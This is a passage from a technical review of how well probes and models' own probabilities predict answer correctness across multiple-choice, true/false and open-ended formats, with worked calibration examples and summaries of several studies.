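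On MMLU, replacing the last option with "none of the above" sharply reduced accuracy and harmed calibration. The probabilities for the new option were much less reliable than those for the option it had replaced. Even the largest model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and putting 20 examples in the prompt did not help. Some questions no longer make sense after this change, but Kadavath and colleagues judged that the vast majority of MMLU questions still did.

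They point out that with ordinary options, the model only has to weigh the options against each other. The formula for the probabilities makes this easy to see. If the model gives option j a score s_j, the option's share of the probability is

p_j = e^(s_j) / Σ e^(s_i)

where the sum runs over all the options. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of −6, −7 and −8 give exactly the same probabilities, because adding a constant to every score changes nothing. The probabilities can thus be well calibrated even if the model cannot tell a list with a good answer from a list of bad ones. "None of the above" requires that judgment, and so does checking a single answer when there are no others to compare it with. Good calibration with visible options is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge its own open-ended answers.

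The 2022 result also holds mainly for pretrained models, before the further training that turns them into chat assistants. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested models trained with human feedback and found them badly calibrated. Dividing the scores by 2.5 largely fixed this on three benchmarks. With two options, this lowers a probability of 0.95 to 0.76.

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, also found consistently miscalibrated option probabilities in 15 later chat models. The 2024 version of the paper gives detailed results for 14 of them on five benchmarks, with about 600,000 prompts. Most were clearly overconfident. More accurate models ranked their right answers above their wrong ones more reliably, with a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and AUROC. GPT-4 Turbo was right 87% of the time and had an AUROC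 of 0.86, while Falcon 7B was right 29% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.52, barely above chance.

Plaut and colleagues found no such link between accuracy and calibration error (correlation −0.21), and they conclude that better chat models will not necessarily be better calibrated. With only 14 models, however, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.67 and 0.36, so their data don't rule out that calibration improves fairly strongly with accuracy. All 14 models also date from 2024 or earlier.

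The ranking was useful even though the probabilities were wrong. In one test, a model gained one point for a right answer, lost two for a wrong one and got zero for not answering. The researchers used just 20 graded questions to choose a probability below which GPT-3.5 Turbo's answer would count as no answer. This raised its score from 1.7 to 27.0 points per 100 questions.

A correctness probe can be calibrated on multiple-choice questions even when the model's own probabilities are not, because the probe is trained on graded answers. A probe on the last layer, at the token before the reply, uses the same hidden state the model uses to compute the letters' probabilities, so it probably relies in part on how much more probable one letter is than the others. On an open-ended question, the model's next token is a word, and one word may be much more probable than the others because it is common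 phrasing rather than because the answer is well supported.

### Hidden states reveal where a question came from

A probe can also appear to predict correctness by recognizing the kind of question. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) show how easily a probe can recognize it in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They tested Qwen3-14B on 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, using LogiQA 2.0 as a test of deduction, ARC-Challenge as a test of induction and αNLI as a test of finding the best explanation. LogiQA 2.0 and ARC-Challenge have four options per question, and αNLI has two.

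At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But the examples of each kind came from a single benchmark, so the probe might have been recognizing the benchmark's vocabulary, style or number of options. To test this, Sahoo and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicted each hidden state from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's reply. They subtracted the prediction from the hidden state and trained a new probe on the remainder. Its accuracy was about 33.5%, close to chance for three equally common kinds.

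This control cannot support the paper's conclusion that the separation came entirely from format. Each kind of reasoning was tested with exactly one benchmark, so subtracting the benchmark's average hidden state also removed the average difference between kinds of reasoning, whatever its cause. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the control may remove real information, and they leave a version that removes only the number of options and the reply length to future work.

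The study also doesn't show how much the number of options contributes. The probe separated the two-option questions from the rest perfectly, but all the two-option questions came from αNLI. It also separated LogiQA from ARC-Challenge almost perfectly, although both have four options. A classifier that used only the number of options scored 33.3%, which is chance for three benchmarks, though the paper counts it as evidence that the number of options partly separates the kinds of reasoning. Used properly, the number of options would give a score of 67%, because a classifier could identify every αNLI question and guess between the other two benchmarks.

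The finding still matters for correctness probes, because accuracy differs between benchmarks. Qwen3-14B was right on 73.2% of the questions in LogiQA, 93.6% in ARC-Challenge and 91.2% in αNLI. A probe that only identified the benchmark and output the model's accuracy on it would have an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.69 on the combined questions. Within each benchmark, its AUROC would be only 0.5, because every question would get the same score.

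Such a probe could give almost any probability in a new format. Open-ended questions have no options, and the part of the hidden state that separated LogiQA from ARC-Challenge may take a value that was absent from the probe's training data. If that value is the same for all open-ended questions, it causes a constant shift unrelated to how often the model is right.

Subtracting the format features and probing again is more informative for correctness than it was for kinds of reasoning. Each benchmark contains both right and wrong answers, so removing the differences between benchmarks leaves the differences within them mostly intact. If the new probe's AUROC stays well above 0.5, the probe is using something besides the source of the question. Reporting AUROC separately for each benchmark is a simpler way to check this.

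However, the subtraction can make the probabilities worse. The corrected hidden states have the same average in all three benchmarks, so a linear probe would give each benchmark's answers an average score of roughly 0.86, the model's overall accuracy. That is about 0.13 too high for LogiQA. Researchers can use the subtraction to test what a probe has learned, but a deployed probe may need to detect the format to be calibrated.

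### Transfer between multiple-choice benchmarks

Probes can improve calibration on new multiple-choice benchmarks without retraining. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, use a neural network with four hidden layers to correct a model's option probabilities. They append each option to the question in turn and average the model's hidden states over that option's tokens. The network uses this average to predict y_j − p_j, where p_j is the model's probability for option j and y_j is 1 if the option is correct and 0 otherwise.

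CORAL adjusts these predictions to sum to zero, then adds them to the original probabilities. For example, if the model gives four options probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.05, and the adjusted predictions are −0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0, the new probabilities are 0.40, 0.50, 0.05 and 0.05. The second option is now the most probable, so CORAL can change the answer as well as the confidence in it.

The researchers trained one version on 10,000 questions from CommonsenseQA and RACE, which test common sense and reading comprehension. They then tested it on four other benchmarks with three chat models of about 7 billion parameters. On average, ECE was 49% lower than with the unmodified model and accuracy was 14% higher, or nearly 8 percentage points. The ECE gains were uneven:

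| Benchmark | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.09 → 0.04 | 0.05 → 0.04 | 0.06 → 0.05 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a described scene) | 0.33 → 0.03 | 0.29 → 0.10 | 0.29 → 0.11 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.11 → 0.11 | 0.18 → 0.07 | 0.17 → 0.11 |
| Math-MC (mathematics) | 0.20 → 0.03 | 0.05 → 0.03 | 0.13 → 0.06 |

ECE fell in all 12 cases, by 6% to 91%. This is good evidence that what the network learned is not specific to its training benchmarks, but the unmodified models may be a weak baseline. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored only 64% on ARC-Challenge before the correction and 74% after it, while Park and colleagues report 91% for the same model and benchmark with the options listed in the prompt. The most likely reason is that CORAL's prompts did not list the options together, so the model could not compare them. If so, some of the improvement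 may come from making up for information that an ordinary multiple-choice prompt includes.

The HellaSwag results also suggest that CORAL's starting probabilities differ from those of a model choosing a letter. Mistral answered 81% of the questions correctly, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.19 of its ECE of 0.33, and underconfidence must account for at least 0.14. Plaut and colleagues, by contrast, found mostly overconfidence in models that chose between visible letters.

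These results don't show that CORAL would work on open-ended questions. All its benchmarks supply a short list of candidates, exactly one of which counts as correct, and CORAL only moves probability from one candidate to another. If the model writes a single answer, CORAL's corrections, which must sum to zero, would leave that answer's probability unchanged. The network would also have to handle answers written by the model, which may be longer than the options it was trained on or wrong in ways that no test-writer thought of. Miao and colleagues say that transfer to free-form answers remains an open question.

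## True/false questions: judging an answer that is supplied

A true/false question gives the model one answer to judge. Confusing the two possible labels, "the proposed answer is true" and "the model's verdict is right", can make a perfect probe look useless.

### When a truth score is read as a correctness score

Suppose a test set has 100 true and 100 false proposed answers, and the model judges 80 of each correctly. A perfect truth probe outputs 1 for every true answer and 0 for every false one, but a researcher misreads its output as the probability that the model's verdict is right.

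| Proposed answer | Probe's output | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 80 | 20 |
| False | 0 | 80 | 20 |

Half of the right verdicts and half of the wrong ones have a score of 1, so the AUROC is 0.5. Verdicts are right 80% of the time whether their score is 1 or 0, so the gaps between score and accuracy are 0.2 and 0.8. The ECE is the average of these gaps, 0.5. The same outputs have an AUROC of 1 and an ECE of 0 when they are read correctly.

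Using 1 minus the score whenever the model replies "False" fixes the mistake.

The mistake is harder to notice if the model favors one verdict. Suppose it is right on 95 of the true answers and 65 of the false ones, which is still 80% overall. The misread probe contains no information about individual verdicts, but it now has an AUROC of 0.73 and an ECE of 0.35 because the model tends to reply "True". It could therefore pass for a mediocre correctness probe that needs recalibration.

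The problem disappears when the model wrote the proposed answer earlier. The proposed answer is then true exactly when the model's original answer is correct, which is what a reader wants to know. The rest of this section therefore uses the truth label.

### From plain statements to answered questions

A truth probe trained on plain statements can also judge answers to questions. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* trained probes on simple statements, such as "The salmon is a fish", and their negations. It then applied the probes, without retraining, to five datasets in which each question or document is followed by an answer or a summary. The main model was Llama-3.1-8B, and the probes read the last token at layer 12.

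| Test set | What the probe judged | Share that was true |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | One right and one wrong option per question | 50% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 20 answers per question, written by the model | 55% |
| SciQ (science, with a passage) | One right and one wrong option per question | 50% |
| BoolQ (yes/no, with a passage) | "Yes" or "no" | About 50% |
| XSum (news articles) | A true or false summary | 50% |

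The MMLU prompts listed all four options and gave the answer as a letter. The probe therefore judged a supplied answer, but the text looked like a completed multiple-choice question.

The researchers compared four types of probe: logistic regression, a small neural network, a "mass-mean" probe and a support vector machine. The mass-mean probe uses the direction from the average hidden state of false statements to that of true ones. The support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest margin between true and false statements. It does not output probabilities, so the researchers fitted a logistic curve to its scores, a method called Platt scaling.

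All four probes carried over to MMLU and TriviaQA, and the support vector machine had both the best discrimination and the best calibration. One likely reason is that Platt scaling sets the spread and constant of its scores in a separate step, using training statements held out from the fitting. Bürger and his co-authors likewise found that a direction learned before the constant carried over better than one from ordinary logistic regression.

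Adding example questions to the prompt usually helped the probes separate true from false answers. It rarely helped calibration. On MMLU and TriviaQA, calibration improved in only one case, the support vector machine on TriviaQA. Elsewhere it sometimes got worse while discrimination got better:

| Probe | Where examples improved discrimination but harmed calibration |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | SciQ and BoolQ |
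| Neural network | BoolQ |
| Mass-mean | XSum |

The researchers suspect overconfidence. Examples in the prompt could cause it by pushing the logits of true and false answers further apart than the improvement in ranking justifies. Anyone who chose a prompt by AUROC alone would prefer the one with examples and might get worse-calibrated probabilities.

The probes did almost as well when three of the five MMLU examples had wrong answers as when all five had right ones. They seem to score the final answer and treat everything before it as context.

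Probes trained on MMLU generally had a lower AUROC on new MMLU questions than the probes trained on plain statements. This is surprising, because training in the same format should help. The training set may have been too small, since 70% of the 5,700 pairs is 3,990 examples, slightly fewer than the 4,096 values in one of this model's hidden states. Plain statements may also give a clearer signal, since judging them takes little reasoning.

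The researchers also used the support vector machine to filter Llama's answers to TriviaQA questions. Of all the answers, 55.29% were correct. The filter gave 80.26% of all the answers a score above 0.5, and 64.06% of those were correct. These figures imply that it rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the correct ones. About 20% of the rejected answers were correct.

These tests are easier on calibration than many real uses would be, because about half the statements in the training set and in every test set were true. Suppose the same model faced harder questions and only 20% of its answers were correct. If nothing else changed, correcting for the new share of correct answers would multiply the odds by 0.25, so a score of 0.7 should become 0.37. A probe calibrated on TriviaQA would be badly overconfident on these questions.

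### Why a model's own answers are harder to judge

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues asked models to judge both human-written answers and their own. For the human-written ones, they took the correct option and a randomly chosen wrong option from each multiple-choice question. They measured the probability each model gave to "(A) True", which they called P(True). Their largest model was well calibrated on these answers, except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

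When the model judged its own answers without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually stayed close to 0.5. Adding 20 examples made calibration reasonable. The examples improved AUROC much less, so the model could already rank its answers, and the examples mainly corrected the numerical level of P(True).

A model tends to write answers it rates as plausible, so its wrong answers differ from wrong options that a researcher picks at random. Suppose the model rates 90 of 100 true answers as plausible, but only 10 of 100 random wrong options. Of the answers rated plausible, 90% are true, so a calibrated probe that relies only on plausibility gives them 0.9. The model then answers 100 new questions, writing only answers it rates as plausible. If 60 are correct, the probe still gives every answer 0.9. Its ECE is 0.3 and its AUROC is 0.5, although neither the probe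 nor the way the model rates plausibility has changed.

Real models sometimes write answers that they would judge implausible, especially when researchers sample answers at random instead of taking the most probable one, and this makes the drop smaller. Kadavath and colleagues give a similar explanation, that a model's own answers may lie close to its boundary between true and false. They also found that models of every size could more easily judge answers written by smaller models, even when the smaller models were judging their own. The difficulty therefore seems to depend on how plausible the wrong answers are as well as on who wrote them.

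*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) also gives little reason to think that models are especially good at judging their own answers. Across five model families of 3 to 72 billion parameters, models that predicted their own correctness had no consistent advantage over models that predicted another's, whether or not the predicting model was given the answer.

Results for P(True) vary widely. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), three models judged their own answers to questions about tables, and their AUROCs were only 0.51 to 0.61. A Gemini model scored 0.51 this way but 0.81 when it stated its confidence in words. A score that barely separates correct answers from incorrect ones can be calibrated only if it is nearly the same for every answer.

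Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, found both good and bad results with the same method. Five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters chose an option and then judged whether it was correct. The baseline confidence was based on the average log-probability the model assigned to the option's tokens.

| Model and benchmark | Baseline AUROC | Self-judgment AUROC |
|---|---|---|
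| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, TruthfulQA | 0.56 | 0.36 |

The 0.89 may reflect how well the model judges supplied answers more than how well it judges its own. Phalod took the option with the highest average token probability as the model's answer, and for Qwen these picks were probably wrong on more than a third of the ARC-Challenge questions. Park and colleagues report 91% accuracy for the same model when it replies with a letter. Many of the wrong picks were therefore options that Qwen would not have chosen by letter, which makes them easier to reject. A different baseline, which sums the token log-probabilities without averaging, often did better than self-judgment on TruthfulQA.

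### When the model is answering a different question

Some bad results for P(True) come from measuring the probability of the wrong token. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the default P(True) in lm-polygraph, a software library for estimating a model's uncertainty. The prompt contains the original question, the proposed answer, and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". The library then takes the probability that the next token is "True". But for the three Qwen3 models tested, which have 4 to 14 billion parameters, the next token was almost always something else.

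On 500 MMLU questions, the most probable token was a letter from A to D in 387 cases for the smallest model and in all 500 for the largest. The letter was often C or D, which were not options in the true/false question. The models were answering the quoted exam question, which ended with its own instruction to reply with a letter. When the researchers deleted that instruction, a letter was the most probable token in at most three of the 500 cases.

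The words "True" and "False" together had a median probability of at most about one in eight billion on MMLU. Even so, their ratio was informative:

| How the researchers read the verdict | AUROC on MMLU | AUROC on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" alone | About chance | Below chance |
| "True" relative to "False" | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| "A" relative to "B", after supplying the start of the reply | 0.63 | 0.87 |

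For example, if "True" has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and "False" has 10⁻¹¹, normalizing them to sum to 1 gives 0.91 for "True". The unnormalized probability of "True" mostly reflects how strongly the model prefers to answer with a letter. If it were used as the probability of correctness, it would be almost 0 for every answer, and the ECE would be about equal to the model's accuracy.

Using the ratio does not always work. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues asked the same models to forecast how many of 100 readers would answer a quoted question correctly. The models again began by answering the question, and their forecasts remained no better than chance even after the researchers rescaled the probabilities of the permitted numbers. Supplying the start of the reply raised the average AUROC from 0.49 to 0.62.

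The experiments involved no probes, but a probe could have the same problem. If its test prompts include an instruction to reply with a letter and its training prompts don't, it will read the same position at test time, but the model will be about to produce a different kind of reply.

### How wording changes what the probe reads

Smaller wording changes also affect truth probes. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* compared bare statements with the same statements placed between the question "Is the following correct?" and the word "Answer:". For simple facts about cities, the probe directions for the two versions were almost perpendicular at many layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. By contrast, probes trained on different wordings of the question had similar directions.

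Probes trained on bare statements did not transfer reliably to the prompt with the question. At some layers, AUROC fell sharply even for simple facts and their negations. The drop was consistently large for statements that required counting, such as how many cities on a list are in Germany.

Asking for a judgment also improved transfer from arithmetic to facts. Probes trained on sums with two operations transferred poorly to simple facts when both were bare statements, but AUROC averaged 0.96 when both came with the question. The question may lead the model to represent "correct" more similarly for arithmetic and for facts.

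The control experiments suggest that the question only partly explains the change in the probe's direction. Replacing the final colon with a period made little difference. Keeping the question but removing "Answer:" left the direction close to that for bare statements. Replacing the question with the nonsense phrase "Green table running bright" and keeping "Answer:" changed the direction considerably, though less than a real question did, and did not improve transfer between tasks. Much of the change in direction therefore seems to come from reading the hidden state after an added word instead of at the end of the statement, while the better transfer seems to require an actual request for judgment.

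Even changes that preserve a statement's meaning can make its truth harder to detect. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos or stray punctuation to statements, changed their word order to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, or translated them into French and Spanish. They tested ten models and trained new probes on each altered version, so a mismatch between training and test wording cannot explain their results.

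For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on simple statements, the probes and P(True) all started with an AUROC of at least 0.96. AUROC then fell as the text became more surprising to the model, and fell faster for P(True) than for the probes. Translation also lowered AUROC, although the translated text was no more surprising than the original. On MMLU, AUROC fell about as fast on questions the model answered correctly as on the full set, so the probe may fail on a question in an altered format even if the model answers it correctly in the usual format.

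The method probably overstates the damage somewhat. Haller and colleagues used the original text to choose the best layer for each probe and kept that layer for the altered text, where another might have worked better. Some typos can also change a statement's meaning, as when one wrong letter in a chemical symbol makes a true statement false.

Neither study measured calibration, so the probabilities might have been wrong even where a new wording left AUROC unchanged. The probes in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* had no constant b.

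### Turning separate scores into a choice

Researchers can convert a multiple-choice question into true/false questions, one per option, and then combine the probe's scores. If a truth probe gives four options scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the scores sum to 2.0. Dividing each score by this sum makes them add up to 1 and turns 0.9 into 0.45.

This step, called normalizing, makes sense when exactly one option is correct. Calibrated scores for the options must add up to 1 on average over many such questions, because each question has one correct option. If the sum averages 2.0, the scores are on average twice as high as they should be.

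A probe trained on one true and one false answer per question would show this error. If it could not distinguish true answers from false ones on a question, it would give every option 0.5, the share of true answers in its training set. With four options, these scores add up to 2.0. Normalizing turns each into 0.25, which is the right value when the probe has no information about which option is correct.

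Dividing by the sum can make the probabilities too cautious when the probe's scores are informative. If the scores are independent evidence about each option and exactly one option is correct, the correct method under probability theory is to normalize the odds, p/(1 − p), instead of the probabilities.

| Option | Score | Score divided by sum | Odds | Odds divided by sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.45 | 9 | 0.82 |
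| B | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

Normalizing the odds also removes a constant shift in the logits, because the shift multiplies all the odds by the same factor, which cancels in the division. It does not correct the spread of the logits, so doubling them in this example would raise option A from 0.82 to 0.98. Evidence about different options is rarely independent, since one error in interpreting the question may make the probe score several options wrongly.

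Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, normalized probe scores to compare them with a model's own answer probabilities. They trained linear probes to classify question-answer pairs as correct or incorrect, scored both possible answers to each question, and normalized the two scores. On SciQ, which has several wrong options per question, they kept only one. The accuracies for GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, were:

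| Dataset | GPT-J's own probabilities | Probe | Weighted average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

The normalized probe scores were well calibrated on all three datasets, while GPT-J's own probabilities were reasonably calibrated only on SciQ. The probes had an advantage because they learned from many graded examples, while GPT-J had none in its prompt. Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would probably have changed the results, especially on CREAK, where GPT-J performed at chance.

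Normalized scores, like a model's own option probabilities, show only how the answers compare with each other. Scores of 0.9 and 0.6 become 0.6 and 0.4 after normalization, and so do scores of 0.3 and 0.2. Only the original scores could show that neither answer is correct.

Judging a model's own answers separately may also rank them better than comparing them does. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) tested a method in which the model selects among several of its answers and a comparative score serves as its confidence. In five of six comparisons, this score was worse than the other self-evaluation methods at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Judging each answer separately improved the ranking in all five. Seeing other answers can still help, as Kadavath and colleagues found: P(True) improved on questions with short answers when the prompt showed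 five of the model's answers but asked for a verdict on only one.

Another problem with normalizing over a model's own answers is that several of them may be correct. If the model writes both "Washington" and "George Washington" and the probe gives each 0.9, dividing by the sum lowers both scores to 0.5. Researchers would first have to group answers with the same meaning, and even then the model might not have given the correct answer.

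## Reading the probe at the question or at the answer

The truth probes in the previous section read the end of a text that already contained an answer. A correctness probe can also read the end of the question, before the model writes anything. Probes at these two positions estimate different probabilities, so both can be calibrated yet score the same answer differently.

### One question, two probabilities

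A question-token probe estimates P(correct | question), the probability that whatever the model answers will be correct. An answer-token probe estimates P(correct | question, answer), the probability that one particular answer is correct. The question-level probability is the average of the answer-level probabilities, with each answer weighted by how likely the model is to give it:

P(correct | question) = Σ P(answer | question) × P(correct | question, answer)

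Suppose a model gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and that A is right with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. Any single answer is either right or wrong, so these probabilities describe a large group of similar questions. The question-level probability is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, whichever answer the model then gives.

| Probe | Score if the model answers A | Score if it answers B | ECE | Expected Brier score | AUROC |
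|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-token | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.246 | 0.50 |
| Answer-token | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.79 |

Both probes are calibrated, so a score of p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p). This gives 0.56 × 0.44 = 0.246 for the question-token probe and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the answer-token probe. The difference of 0.086 is the variance of the answer-level probabilities around their average. It would be zero only if A and B were equally likely to be right.

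The AUROC of 0.50 applies only within this group of questions. On a mixed test set, a question-token probe can have a high AUROC by giving easy questions higher scores than hard ones. But it cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

Question-level probabilities also depend on how the model chooses its tokens. Models often choose each token at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable token, so in this example it would always answer A and be right 80% of the time. The hidden state at the end of the question would be the same, so the question-token probe would still output 0.56, for an ECE of 0.24. The answer-token probe would output 0.8 and remain calibrated.

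A change of format can have a similar effect, because options change which answers the model is likely to give.

### What the hidden state contains in each format

| Format | What the model has read by the end of the question | What an answer token is |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice | The question and every option | A letter |
| True/false | The question and the answer to be judged | A verdict |
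| Open-ended | The question only | One word, or part of one, in a sentence |

Park and colleagues found that in multiple-choice questions, the last hidden state before the reply often indicates which letter the model will pick. Reading the probe after the letter therefore adds little information about the model's choice, at least when the model replies immediately.

For true/false questions, where to read the probe depends on the label. If the label is "the proposed answer is true", the question already contains everything the probe has to judge, and the model's verdict doesn't change the label. If the label is "the model's verdict is right", the verdict matters a great deal. Suppose the proposed answer is true with probability 0.9 and the model replies "True" 80% of the time, whether or not the answer is true. Before the model gives its verdict, the probability that the verdict will be right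 is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Afterwards, the probability is 0.9 if the verdict is "True" and 0.1 if it is "False".

On an open-ended question, a question-token probe has to rely on signs that the model will find the answer, such as whether it recognizes the person the question is about. An answer-token probe has more information, but someone must first decide which token to read. In "The first president was George Washington, who took office in 1789", the word that determines whether the answer is right is "Washington", which comes in the middle of the sentence.

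Keeping a probe "at the same position" during a format shift therefore doesn't keep its input the same.

### Predicting success from the question alone

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained their P(IK) classifier on the question-level probability directly. If 20 of the 30 answers they sampled for a question were correct, the question went into the training set 20 times with the label 1 and 10 times with the label 0. The output with the lowest log loss is 20/30, or 0.67. Grading one answer per question would give the same target on average, but with noisier labels.

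Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tried a simpler method on six open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each question and computed the mass-mean direction, which here runs from the average state for questions the model answered incorrectly to the average for those it answered correctly. A question's score is its position along that direction.

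They learned each direction from TriviaQA and tested it on five other datasets. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression on a numerical summary of the question's text, produced by a separate OpenAI model. This baseline did not use the hidden states of the model whose correctness it predicted. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the six models.

| Test set | Direction in the model's hidden states | Text-only baseline |
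|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (new questions) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

The baseline did better than the direction on TriviaQA for five of the six models, but the direction did better in 23 of 24 comparisons on the next four datasets. The baseline probably learned which kinds of trivia question are hard, while the hidden states also contain information about what the particular model knows. On simple arithmetic, the confidence that Llama 3.3 70B stated in words was a better predictor than the direction, with an AUROC of 0.91 against 0.84.

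The directions clearly failed on GSM8K. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models represent factual and mathematical correctness differently, but the same directions worked well on sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", so arithmetic itself is not the obstacle. A more likely explanation is that a word problem takes several steps, and the model has not carried them out when the probe reads the question. Even directions learned from GSM8K itself classified only 65 to 67% of its questions correctly. The models' accuracy on GSM8K was only 11 to 44%, which suggests that they answered without writing out their working.

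All six datasets are open-ended. The researchers avoided multiple-choice questions so that lucky guesses would not affect the labels. Their results are therefore evidence of transfer between subjects within one format, but do not show what happens when answer options are added or removed.

To turn positions along a direction into probabilities, a researcher would also have to fit a logistic curve to the positions of graded answers, as in Platt scaling. A position measures a distance between hidden states, so it can take any value, and the halfway point between the averages for correct and incorrect answers doesn't mean a 50% chance of being correct. If the positions of correct and incorrect answers have bell-shaped distributions of equal width, the probability of being correct at the halfway point equals the model's overall accuracy. For a model that is right on 80% of the questions, an answer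 at that point has an 80% chance of being correct.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did not do this, but they did use training data to choose a threshold between "will be correct" and "will be incorrect". For Ministral 8B on the questions about cities, the TriviaQA direction had an AUROC of 0.84, but its threshold gave an accuracy of 0.50, compared with 0.77 for a direction and threshold learned from the city questions. For Mistral 7B, the TriviaQA threshold carried over much better, with an accuracy of 0.77 compared with 0.81. The Ministral result looks like a constant shift in the scores. If so, a logistic curve fitted on TriviaQA would probably also have given badly wrong probabilities for cities.

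Some of the models' wrong answers were "I don't know", and the probe gave these questions lower scores than questions with ordinary wrong answers. Part of the AUROC therefore comes from predicting that the model will decline to answer, which a reader can see from the answer without a probe. With lettered options, the model might guess on the same questions instead, so a low score would mean a higher chance of a correct answer than it did in training.

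### Which token of the answer to read

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues used "exact answer tokens" to mean the part of a reply that determines whether it is right, such as "Washington". Their probes on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters detected errors better at these tokens than at the end of the reply. They measured the probes' discrimination but not their calibration.

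Exact answer tokens are easy to find in a multiple-choice reply, where the letter is usually the first token. In an open-ended reply, researchers need a text search or another language model to find them, and a reply such as "I don't know" has none. The search can fail more often on unusual answers, which may be wrong more often. Leaving those answers out would make the probe look better than it is.

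Computer programs rarely have one token that determines whether they are correct. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, compared four positions in programs written by four open-weight models. He counted a program as correct if it passed every test in a set. His probes were XGBoost classifiers, which combine many small decision trees, and they read the last layer. He trained and tested a separate probe at each position.

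The table gives results for two of the models on LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, and BigCodeBench, whose tasks require software libraries. The number after each AUROC is the Brier skill score, the fraction by which the probe lowers the Brier score compared with always predicting the overall accuracy. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for no improvement, and negative if the constant prediction is better.

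| Token | Qwen3-Coder, LiveCodeBench | GPT-OSS-20B, LiveCodeBench | Qwen3-Coder, BigCodeBench | GPT-OSS-20B, BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First of the reply | 0.86 / 0.34 | 0.78 / 0.11 | 0.65 / 0.04 | 0.64 / 0.04 |
| First of the code | 0.88 / 0.43 | 0.86 / 0.40 | 0.59 / 0.02 | 0.60 / 0.03 |
| Last of the code | 0.90 / 0.46 | 0.86 / 0.34 | 0.68 / 0.10 | 0.64 / −0.03 |
| Last of the reply | 0.90 / 0.48 | 0.86 / 0.35 | 0.67 / 0.07 | 0.65 / 0.06 |

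Later tokens generally gave better predictions. Klassert also tested a second version of the BigCodeBench prompts, which makes 12 combinations of model and prompt set. The last token of the code or of the reply gave the best AUROC in all 12 combinations and the best Brier skill score in 11.

The gain from reading the probe at the answer was often modest. On LiveCodeBench, the probe for Qwen3-Coder had an AUROC of 0.86 at the first token of the reply, and reading the finished program raised this by only 0.04. The hidden state at the first token is probably similar for all ten programs that the model wrote for a problem, so the first-token probe must have relied mainly on the problem's difficulty.

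A higher or equal AUROC did not guarantee better probabilities. For GPT-OSS-20B on BigCodeBench, AUROC was 0.64 at both the first token of the reply and the last token of the code, but the Brier skill score fell from 0.04 at the first position to −0.03 at the second. Ranking was about equally good at both, so the lower score is probably due to worse calibration at the last token of the code.

Combining token positions did not consistently help. Probes that read both the first and last tokens did about as well as the best single-token probe. Most probes that read the whole sequence of code tokens did too, although some did clearly worse. The last hidden state therefore seems to contain most of the useful information from earlier ones.

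No result in the table comes from a probe trained at one position and tested at another. Klassert separately tested probes trained at random positions near the end of the reply and concludes that transfer between positions is feasible, but those positions are all inside the reply. Moving a probe from the end of the question to an answer is a bigger change, because by then the model has committed to an answer.

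### After the reasoning and before the answer

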